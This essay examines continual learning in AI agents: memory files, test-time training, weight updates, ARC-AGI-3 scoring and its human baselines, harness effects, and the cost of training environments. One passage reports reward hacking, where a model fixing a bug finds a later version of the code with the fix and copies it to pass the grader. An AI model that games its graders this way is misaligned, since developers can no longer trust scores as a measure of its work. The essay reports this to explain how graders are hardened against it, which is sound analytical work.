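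Language models now supply much of the prior experience that AdA got from XLand, and reinforcement learning can teach them to make better use of a record of their own work. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried this with an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and GRPO makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that beat the group's average. With GRPO added, the agent still saved time on documentation, but on the database repairs it went back to running queries before submitting. Average success rose only slightly, from 49.4% to 51.6%, though adding GRPO raised the average under all four rules for choosing what to keep.

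### Training and reasoning on the spot

A system can also change its weights to solve a single problem. In *test-time training*, it builds a small training set from the problem, updates its weights, answers, and then usually restores the old weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues list several ways to build the training set. The system can look up similar cases, use the worked examples that came with the problem, or create variations on inputs where its predictions are uncertain. If it has questions but no answers, it can generate many answers and reward the most common one, which works only if the majority is right.

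ARC puzzles suit this method because a system can hide the answer to one of a puzzle's examples, train on the others and check itself against the hidden one. The puzzles also became harder between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without changing format, so a method that merely suited the format had less to gain. The winners of the 2025 competition used training on the spot in addition to preparing with generated puzzles. Measuring how much the training on the spot added would require running the same system without it.

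A direct comparison was less encouraging. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight ways of updating a small language model, Qwen3-8B. One of them, In-place TTT, adjusts some of the weights for each input and then resets them. Its accuracy stayed flat or fell over a sequence of three unrelated tasks. The reset explains part of this, because the model can't build on changes it has discarded. It also means that test-time training has to repeat the same computation every time a problem of the same type comes back.

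Long reasoning doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes out intermediate steps, checking a rule against the examples and trying another if it fails. It can reject ten rules this way before making a move in the game, so computation replaces practice. If the reasoning text is lost, so is the work it contains. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, which suggests that losing this text can lower performance substantially.

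Reasoning can't supply facts that the model has neither learnt nor been given, such as a customer's negotiated 12% discount on copper pipe. A solution that takes a lot of reasoning may also depend on earlier training, as Gemini 3 Deep Think's familiarity with ARC's colour code suggests.

### Notes and stored skills

*Continual learning* is learning that happens while an AI system is in use and lasts from one job to the next. The simplest way to get it is to save files and leave the model's weights unchanged. The *harness*, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, can store notes, past cases or working procedures and add the relevant ones to the model's input later. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex already work this way. Their developers have set up routines for memory and skills, and the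 agent has some choice within them about what to keep and reuse.

A file lasts until someone edits or deletes it, and the owner can read it, which she can't do with weights. Reusing it takes as much computation as the model needs to find and read it. A stored program can take even less, because the agent runs it instead of working out the discount again.

Choosing what to write down is hard. Asawa and colleagues compared several memory systems that all used GPT-5.4. The model's gain was 20.1% with its full history in the input and 20.2% with Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. When the model kept its own notepad, the gain was only 7.8%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as using the full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory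 systems, but their results support this only for the notepad and the playbook, not for Mem0.

The stored lessons were often too general or out of date. But when conditions changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained more of what it had learned than any other system in the test, although it was slower to pick up what was new. The comparison also favours full histories, because the sequences were only tens of problems long. The history from a year of invoices won't fit in any context window, so someone or something will have to summarise it.

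Better feedback may help an agent more than a better way of organizing stored information. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored verdicts on its work and corrections that arrived afterwards. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed, leaving 62 unsolved. These are large improvements, though a ratio can make a small gain from a low starting point look large (a rise from 5% to 13% is also 2.6-fold). The corrections also take human effort if staff have to write them.

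*Continual Learning Exam* describes the test that comes closest to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each. In one sequence, the agent maintains an old processor design. It lists the bug fixes the design lacks, measures a fault, adapts the fixes, checks security and then writes a notice for customers, using its earlier results as it goes. To reach the next assignment, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. If it fails, the sequence ends and the remaining assignments count as failures. Files of notes and skills carry over, but the model's weights don't change.

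The best of 17 systems was Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness. With feedback and a second try after each failure, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences. The authors take such results as a sign of how hard sustained learning is for current agents. However, an agent that neither learnt nor forgot anything, with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment, would finish about 24% of the sequences (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). The later assignments also have longer checklists, so an agent that did learn might still show no improvement. The authors acknowledge that measuring what the retained knowledge contributes would require a matched run with the memory reset before each sequence.

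Their results do show that a score depends on the harness as well as the model. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. The two harnesses differ in more than their memory, so the gap doesn't measure learning either.

### Changing the weights on the job

Updating the weights during use would store the lesson without filling the context window, and the model wouldn't have to process it again. But each update takes computation and can damage skills the model has already learned, because the same weights serve many skills. This damage is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers have known about it since 1989, when work on small networks showed that training on a second task could overwrite the first.

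So far, agents have learned less from weight updates than from a good record. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, GRPO alone raised success from 28.8% to 37.0%, while the record alone raised it to 49.4%. They also tried *self-distillation*, which trains the model to make the predictions it would make if it could see a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. This lowered average success slightly, to 27.1%. GRPO matched the record only on the database repairs, with 33.1% against 32.7%. That sequence was twice as long as the others, so weight updates may need more time, but a difference this small could be chance.

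The agent also practiced under favorable conditions. It made 16 attempts at a time on the same task, and an automatic grader scored each one. To copy this, the plumbing supplier would need a test version of its ledger and a program to check whether invoices were correct. Building these would be much of the work required for the simulated training described earlier.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measured forgetting directly by training Qwen3-8B on using software tools, then on questions about finance, then on biology, with 500 examples of each, and testing it on all three throughout. Only one of the eight methods left all three final scores at or above their starting level. That method limits forgetting by adding a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of its previous version.

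GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt, forgot more than any of them even though it never changed the weights. Its finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain after GEPA revised the prompt for biology. A firm could avoid this by saving the finance prompt and reusing it for finance questions, if the harness can identify which prompt a job needs.

Remembering everything is also a fault when the world changes. Another experiment tested whether each method could replace facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, without disturbing other facts. The paper calls failure to do this *catastrophic memorizing*. The methods that had best protected old skills were poor at correcting old facts, probably because the same penalty protects both skills and facts. GRPO was best at replacing facts, but it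 was sensitive to errors in the reward.

These authors conclude that rewriting the prompt is not enough in most situations, which seems to contradict the good results for plain records. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the agent in one database or one code library, where records of earlier jobs are relevant to the current one. The sequence from tools to finance to biology has no such overlap. An agent that stays with one ledger may therefore need only a well-kept record, while one that moves between departments needs a way to add skills without losing old ones. No method in these tests did that reliably while also keeping its facts up to date, and forecasters disagree about how much this will delay automation.

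### What each mechanism saves

The table compares each mechanism with learning the same task without it. It leaves out the cost of the original pre-training.

| Mechanism | What persists | Which costs it reduces | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a pre-trained model | New weights, until someone replaces them | Human effort and agent effort, because it needs fewer examples; compute, compared with training from scratch | Risk to other skills |
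| In-context learning | Nothing, once the text leaves the input | Human effort and agent effort | Compute to read the text at every use |
| Learning to learn by reinforcement | The ability to learn, but not what the agent learnt about one task | Agent effort; compute on each new task | A very large amount of training beforehand |
| Test-time training | Usually nothing, because the weights reset | Human effort and agent effort, because a few examples go further | Compute for every problem |
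| Long reasoning | Nothing, unless the harness saves it | Agent effort, because the model tests ideas before acting | Compute for every problem |
| Notes and stored skills | Files, until someone edits or deletes them | Agent effort on related tasks; compute, when a stored program replaces reasoning | Compute to write and search the files; errors from stale notes |
| Weight updates during use | Changed weights, from one job to the next | Agent effort on later tasks; compute to reread old experience | Compute for each update; human effort if no grader exists; forgetting |

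## Counting the agent's own practice

Most of these mechanisms reduce agent effort, the practice an agent needs on the task itself. Measuring how much they save requires counting that practice, which researchers have done in frames, actions, games, examples and hours of play. A careless conversion between these units can make an agent appear to learn four times as fast as it does.

### Frames, decisions and hours

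Researchers have tested learning agents on old Atari video games more than on almost anything else, and the units for measuring practice in these games are easy to mix up. A *frame* is one image on the screen, and the games show 60 a second. Agents usually choose a move every fourth frame and hold it until the next choice, so they make 15 decisions a second. In a paper, "steps" may mean either frames or decisions.

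The traditional practice budget is 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames per second, that is about 926 hours, or nearly 39 days of continuous play. A newer, much smaller budget is 100,000 decisions, which at four frames each comes to 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours. The traditional budget is therefore 500 times larger. Dividing 200 million by 100,000 gives 2,000, but that compares frames with decisions.

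Games are harder to convert into hours. AlphaZero played 44 million games in its full chess training, but a computer playing itself moves much faster than a person, so the number of hours depends on whose pace we assume. At an hour per game, the total is about 5,000 years of continuous play.

An "action" can be almost any size. According to Playground.ru, a Russian games site, four agents running Google's model Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by writing and running 2,783 short programs, which ran for an average of 33.5 seconds each. If each program counts as one action, the average action lasts as long as 500 Atari decisions. Action counts are therefore comparable only between learners that have the same task and the same controls.

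Hours of play are a better unit for comparing practice across tasks, at least for tasks that run in real time. Invoicing doesn't run in real time, so the natural unit for it is the number of invoices.

### What game-playing agents needed

The best-known figures come from agents trained on a single game, like those Ngo described. This table puts them into hours.

| Agent | Practice as reported | Hours of play |
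|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015), for each Atari game | 200 million frames | 926 |
| AlphaStar (2019), for StarCraft II | Up to 200 years per agent | 1.75 million |
| OpenAI Five (2019), for Dota 2 | 45,000 years | 394 million |
| EfficientZero (2021), for each Atari game | 100,000 decisions | 1.9 |

DQN was a DeepMind program that learnt to play video games from the screen image and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a separate network for each of 49 games. On 29 of them, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional human tester's score.

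StarCraft II and Dota 2 are much longer and more complicated games, in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, beat two professional StarCraft players after imitating human games and then playing against other versions of itself. The 200 years covers only one agent in a league of many, so the whole league practised for longer. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a game between teams of five. OpenAI's figure is in years of matches, and would be five times as high if we counted each player's practice separately.

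These figures show how much practice the methods of that time used when practice was easy to get and nobody was trying very hard to use less. When researchers did try, the requirement for Atari fell quickly. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) let their agent, EfficientZero, make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. On a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%, its mean score was 194% and its median 109%. The median is more informative, because a few games in which an agent scores many times as much as a person can pull up the mean. EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the mean to about 243% and the median to about 129% with the same amount of practice.

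EfficientZero learns to predict what its moves will lead to, then searches through these predictions before it acts. It also reviews its old games to work out what it should have done. It therefore learns far more from each second of play than DQN did, but this takes extra computation.

This result is evidence against treating a small amount of practice as the sign of a generalisation-based approach. EfficientZero starts each game from random weights, with no prior experience, and needs about two hours of practice. It learns this quickly partly because researchers spent years refining algorithms on these same games, and partly because Atari games are simple and give frequent feedback through points. Since a narrow agent can learn a simple task quickly, a small amount of practice indicates reuse of earlier learning only if the task is too hard to learn from scratch in that time.

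### How ARC-AGI-3 counts practice

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games released in March 2026, was the first of the ARC tests to count practice directly. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls may include up to five keys, an undo key, and clicking on a cell. The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so a slow model is at no disadvantage.

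Each key press, click or undo counts as one action, starting with the first. The count therefore includes both *exploration*, or finding out what the keys do and what the goal is, and *execution*, or carrying out a plan. Suppose a model presses keys 12 times before it notices that one of them rotates a bar, then needs 8 more presses to rotate the bar into place. It has used 20 actions. A test with an uncounted practice period would have recorded only the last 8 and left out the 12 in which the model learned what the key does.

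Every game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so someone who understood the first few levels has less to explore in the next. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers tried to limit success by luck by aiming for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it solves the first level of one public game once in 355.

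### The score

The score for a level compares the agent's actions with a human baseline, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level:

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Here $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took. A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

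In this invented game, people need 100 actions and the agent needs 170.

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Total | 100 | 170 | | 15 | 6.75 |

The game score is 6.75 divided by 15, or 45%. The agent finished every level but used 1.7 times as many actions as people did, so by a simple ratio it was about 59% as efficient. The score is lower mainly because of the squaring, since the same weights without squaring would give 63%.

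The foundation scores levels separately because their lengths differ so much. In one public game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5, so a single total would mostly measure level 6. Later levels get more weight because a player can sometimes get through the early ones by luck. The foundation squares the ratio to widen the gap between nearly human performance and much worse performance. Without squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. Squaring is a choice about how to present results, and a forecaster can undo it.

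The official test also stops an agent once it has used five times the human count of actions on a level. An agent that finishes just within that limit scores (1/5)², or 4%, which is the lowest possible score for a completed level. One of the foundation's own examples therefore couldn't occur on its leaderboard. In the example, people need 10 actions and an agent that takes 100 scores 1%, but an official run would stop the agent at 50 actions and give it zero for the level.

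### A cap with two readings

An agent can earn extra credit for beating the human baseline, but published sources give different maximums. The formula in the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation also allows a level "at most 1.15", and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the cap as rising from 100% to 115%. Very likely, 115% is the intended maximum and the printed formula has the square in the wrong place.

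The two readings can give scores that differ by several points. If the agent in the table had finished level 5 in 20 actions, half the human number, its game score would be 75% with the lower cap and about 81% with the higher one. Under both readings, speed on one level can make up for slowness on another, but not for a level the agent never finished. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was.

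The Decoder reported that at launch an agent got no bonus for beating people, and the baseline was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 18 and 25 actions, and an agent takes 20. The agent's run scores (12/20)², or 36%, under the old rule and (15/20)², or 56%, under the new one. ARC Prize says the change moved actual scores by only about half a percentage point, but comparisons over time should still use scores from the same rules.

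### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The foundation compares models from different companies by running them in one simple harness. The harness gives each model the same prompt and carries forward only what the model writes in its replies. These are some of their scores on the 55 private games that the foundation uses for such models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
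| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first score comes from the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, so it follows the revised rules. GPT-5.5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test that model only at its "high" reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting and 62.7% at its maximum setting, a record for this harness. Each company defines its own settings, so comparing two models at "high" may not be fair.

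The early scores are so low that slow learning can't be the main explanation. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/21, or 4.8%. Opus 4.6 averaged about a tenth of that, so on most games it must have failed to finish even the introductory level at near human speed. Most of the rise since March must therefore come from models solving levels they previously couldn't.

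Part of Opus 5's gain may come from familiarity with the games. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic, unlike the makers of earlier models, developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was in a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. A general jump in Opus 5's learning ability is therefore less likely than its ARC score alone would suggest. Whether Astra, which scored more than twice as high on ARC, made such a jump remains open.

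### Why 62.7% is not a learning speed

It is tempting to read 62.7% as meaning that Astra learns at 62.7% of human speed, or needs 1.6 times as much practice. The score doesn't support either reading. At least three very different agents could get about the same number:

- An agent that solves every level with 1.26 times the human number of actions scores 63%, because 1/1.26² is about 0.63.
- One that matches people on 63% of the games, and fails the first level of all the others, also scores 63%.
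- In games of five levels, an agent that matches people on the first four and always fails the last scores 67%.

We know how much practice the first agent needed, but for the other two we know this only for the levels they finished. On the levels they didn't finish, five times the human count wasn't enough. They might have needed six times as much, or might never have finished. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such data *censored*. They can't calculate the average survival time directly because they don't yet know how long those patients will live.

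ARC Prize doesn't report how many of the points missing from Astra's 62.7% score were lost to slow successes and how many to failures, but other evidence suggests that failures account for most of them. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI systems to solve games but need many more actions than people. Instead, it observed a "binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. In a different harness that preserves more of its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

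Agents may fail some tasks because their harness discards their reasoning rather than because they learn slowly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when its harness kept its reasoning.

A forum commenter, momom2, has argued that the scoring is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether the AI matches the best people. This exaggerates what the formula does, since the baseline is now the median player, and an agent that takes 1.5 times as many actions still gets 44%. The complaint is fairer as a description of the results. If models mostly either understand a game or don't, their average score will mostly depend on how many games they understand, whatever the formula.

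A forecaster would learn more from three figures: the share of levels solved within the human count, within twice that count, and within five times. Suppose an agent solves 55 levels in 100 within the human count, 65 within twice and 70 within five times. We can't calculate its average practice, because 30 levels are censored. We can still tell that its median is within the human count, because it solved more than half the levels within that count. The figures also show separately that the agent learns most of these tasks quickly and that it leaves almost a third unsolved even with five times the human amount of practice, both of which matter for automation.

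### Reasoning that costs no actions

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the state of the game, so it does not count reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model. The foundation chose this measure because it allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

A model can therefore use fewer actions by thinking longer. In one game, Astra wrote out a whole sequence of moves, in a shorthand it had made up, before acting on it. The plan was to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. In another harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote programs that modelled a game and searched for solutions.

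The scores by reasoning setting show how much this can matter. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. With reasoning switched off, however, it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at the low setting, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. All of these runs used the same rules for counting actions, and presumably the same weights, so a model's action count is incomplete without the amount of reasoning it used.

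Leaving reasoning out of the count does little harm for the plumbing supplier's owner if her agent can think about each invoice for ten minutes at little expense, because she can't get more real invoices for it to practise on. If the thinking costs more than a clerk's wages, the count leaves out the main expense.

### Copies that share what they learn

Unlike a person, an AI agent can run as many copies at once and pool what they learn, which is how OpenAI Five fitted 45,000 years of Dota into ten months. We can therefore count practice per copy or across all copies. The four Minecraft agents, which shared a memory, each spent 27 hours and 14 minutes finishing the game, for a total of about 109 agent-hours.

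Notes can also pass from one model to another. Agno, a company that makes software for agents, reports that the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6. The test used the public games, and Agno has an interest in the result. If the notes described the same games, the small model had little left to discover, and anyone who counted only its actions would overestimate how fast it learns, because GPT-5.6 had already done the exploring.

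A tester should count the practice of every copy and every model whose experience contributed to the result. The tester should also record elapsed time separately, because copies working in parallel can shorten it without reducing the total practice.

How much time extra copies save depends on the task. Ten copies of an agent can play ten games at once, but in the accounts office they would share the same six new invoices a day. The 400 invoices that agent B needed to reach 95% would take 67 working days to arrive, however many copies were running. A software company that serves 500 plumbing suppliers of this size sees 3,000 invoices a day, so if its customers let it pool them, its agent could see 400 in about an hour. Part of what the agent learnt would be wrong for any particular supplier, as agent A's habits were. Even so, firms with access to many customers' work have a considerable advantage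 in teaching agents, which a count of practice per copy does not show.

### Actions that do damage

*ARC-AGI-3* also treats its action count as a measure of risk, on the grounds that an agent that acts less is less exposed to hazards. This is true on average for agents that take similar kinds of action. But a harmless key press and one that loses a life each count as one action, and in games with an undo key, reversing a mistake may take only one more.

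The Minecraft run shows what an agent can do when its mistakes do little harm. The four agents died 605 times, including 69 times to the dragon they had to kill at the end. When the dragon got stuck in one phase of the fight, all four spent six minutes deliberately jumping into the void to make the game reload it. This was sensible because characters in Minecraft come back after they die. An agent that made mistakes this freely while learning to keep a firm's books could bankrupt the firm.

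Counting actions can even make a reckless agent look like the faster learner. Suppose two agents start on the new ledger without knowing whether the discount comes before or after tax. One sends a customer a bill and waits to see if he complains. The other opens two old invoices, compares them, and asks the clerk before sending anything. The second agent uses more actions, so it looks like the slower learner, though most owners would prefer it.

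Converting damage into actions would require deciding how many actions each kind of mistake is worth, and the answer would differ from firm to firm. Counting the damage separately is simpler. The owner could record that one agent reached her standard after 30 invoices but sent nine wrong bills to customers, and that another took 45 invoices and sent no wrong bills.

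## Counting the human work behind each new task

Neither of those records includes the time people spent on the agent. If the clerk first spent two weeks writing out rules for every kind of discount, 30 invoices of practice is weak evidence that the agent learns fast, because the clerk had already done much of the work. Published results usually give a score and sometimes a price, so a forecaster often has to estimate the hours of human work.

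### What to record

The table lists the kinds of work, with examples from the plumbing supplier. How often people have to do the work matters most for a forecast. Work that serves every task takes less time per task as the agent takes on more of them, but work that people must repeat at every use can't be shared across tasks.

| Kind of work | At the plumbing supplier | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | The owner decides which invoices the agent handles and how many errors she will accept | Once per task |
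| Instructions | The clerk writes down whether discounts come before tax | Once per task, and again when the rules change |
| Demonstrations | The clerk records herself entering invoices | Once per task |
| Labels | Staff mark old invoices as right or wrong | Once per task |
| Simulated environment | Programmers build a copy of the ledger with invented customers | Once per piece of software |
| Grader | A programmer writes a check on the totals | Once per task |
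| Harness | The agent's developer builds its tools and memory | Once for all tasks |
| Supervision | The clerk corrects the agent while it practises, then checks its finished invoices | Once per task for practice, at every use for checking |

The human hours for one task are then

$$H = \frac{F}{n} + T + u\,m$$

where F is the hours of work that n tasks share, T is the hours for this task alone, u is the hours each use takes, and m is the number of uses. Suppose a developer spent 2,000 hours on a harness that serves 10,000 tasks, and the supplier's staff spend 15 hours on set-up. The clerk then takes 30 seconds to check each of the year's 1,500 invoices. The total is 0.2 + 15 + 12.5, or 27.7 hours. If she is still checking after five years, that alone will have taken 62.5 hours, four times as long as the set-up.

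The owner should also count work that led nowhere. Instructions that fit on half a page may have taken a week of failed drafts.

The number of tasks, n, is easy to overestimate, because people who build a tool for a few tasks may expect it to serve many more.

### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation tested this expectation by hiring researchers to build general harnesses around AI models. The researchers targeted three of the public games and could not see the others. The foundation then ran the harnesses on the full public set.

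On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The model was the same, so the gain on TR87 came from the harness people had built around it. The foundation points out that the model could evidently read the grid and send its moves, but lacked a strategy. The score counts only the agent's actions, so the hours researchers spent on the harness don't lower it. A reader who saw only the 97.1% would credit the model with learning that the researchers had partly done.

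The foundation concludes that such harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but not on unseen ones. Its own example fits this conclusion poorly. TR87 isn't one of the three games the foundation names as targets, so unless the researchers had come across it some other way, their work carried over to a game they hadn't seen, though not to BP35. The example is better evidence that n is hard to predict than that it is always small. If a harness took 400 hours to build and helped with 5 games out of 25, its builders would have spent 80 hours for each game it helped with, and they could not have known this before the test.

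### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day and for the same private games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only what the model writes down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. The two scores also used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, because at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

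The argument for counting the higher score is that this engineering is part of the agent. OpenAI had argued this in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on the same two features. Both are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, and neither contains anything about games. ARC's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and a person who had to work out the game again after each key press would also do badly. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

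The argument against allowing outside help is that it spoils the comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. If each company designs its own context management, a difference between two companies' scores may come from the models or from the engineering around them. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built.

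The 62.7% score is the right one for ranking models, because a ranking needs the same harness for all of them. For forecasting automation, the 99.9% score is more informative, because the forecaster needs to know how much human work the next task will take, and OpenAI's engineers don't have to rebuild compaction for a plumbing supplier's ledger. The hours they spent building it belong in F, and come to almost nothing per task when divided among all the tasks that ChatGPT and Codex handle. Hours spent writing a strategy for one kind of puzzle belong in T.

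Work that people do outside the agent can also move inside it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up in the models' own software. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a method outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### What a training environment contains

Developers also pay for human work long before a customer uses the model, by buying environments for it to practise in. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. An *environment* is the set of actions the model can take and the things they affect, such as files or a simulated website. A *task* is a prompt plus a grader that scores the result.

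One example, which is close to invoicing, uses a working imitation of Excel as its environment. In one task, the model must make a table of revenue by region from a sheet of raw data, and the grader compares that table with a correct one. The same imitation can support hundreds of tasks, so the hours spent building it are spread across them, but each task still needs its own prompt and correct answer.

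Graders differ in how much human judgement goes into them. *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) lists several kinds, from an exact match with a known answer, through programs that test the model's code, to checklists and other models acting as judges. A good slide presentation is harder to check than a sum. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a vendor might hire management consultants and designers to write a scoring guide and grade sample slides, then sell the guide with a copy of PowerPoint.

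Much of the labour goes into making graders that a model can't cheat, which Barber and Denain's interviewees named as their main concern. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix and copy it. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such gaps. Even widely used graders can be wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and found substantial faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's AI data companies.

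Tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model being trained, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. The work that goes into a task is therefore useful for only a limited time, and the next model may need harder tasks.

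For coding, developers can avoid much of this labour by reusing work that programmers did for other reasons. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a project that began with about 450,000 proposed changes to public software. The project kept those that came with tests, had a language model write installation instructions, and checked that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks, about 5% of the original set. Each task took very little new human effort, but only because programmers had already written the bug reports, fixes and tests. Firms have a similar stock of past work if they have years of corrected invoices, but not if they settle their disputes by telephone.

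### What environments cost, in money and in hours

These are the prices that Barber and Denain collected.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract for one quarter | From $300,000 to over $1 million |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

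Chinese developers pay similar sums for recordings of real work. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports a price of about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for one complete recording of a workplace task.

To convert a task's price into hours of work, we need to know the expert's share of the price and hourly pay. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to figures from The Information cited in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives Mercor's average pay as $111 an hour. If those figures hold for the whole market, a task that costs $200 to $2,000 includes about 1.2 to 12 hours of expert work.

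The same method gives a rough estimate of the total work. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so its contractors received about $409 million, which would pay for 3.7 million hours. That is equivalent to 3,700 people working full time for those six months. The total includes grading and evaluation as well as environments, and 91% of the revenue came from companies that develop AI models.

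Public figures for how many environments developers buy are incomplete. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If Anthropic went ahead and spent all of that on tasks at the usual prices, it could buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. ChinaTalk puts American companies' sales of data to Chinese labs at roughly half a billion dollars, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this covers data services in general and that nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

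Adding up what every lab spends would overstate the hours of human work, because vendors sell the same environment several times. ChinaTalk says that each sale after the first costs the vendor practically nothing. The premium for exclusive rights may mean that vendors expect four or five buyers for an environment sold without them, although labs probably pay part of that premium for secrecy.

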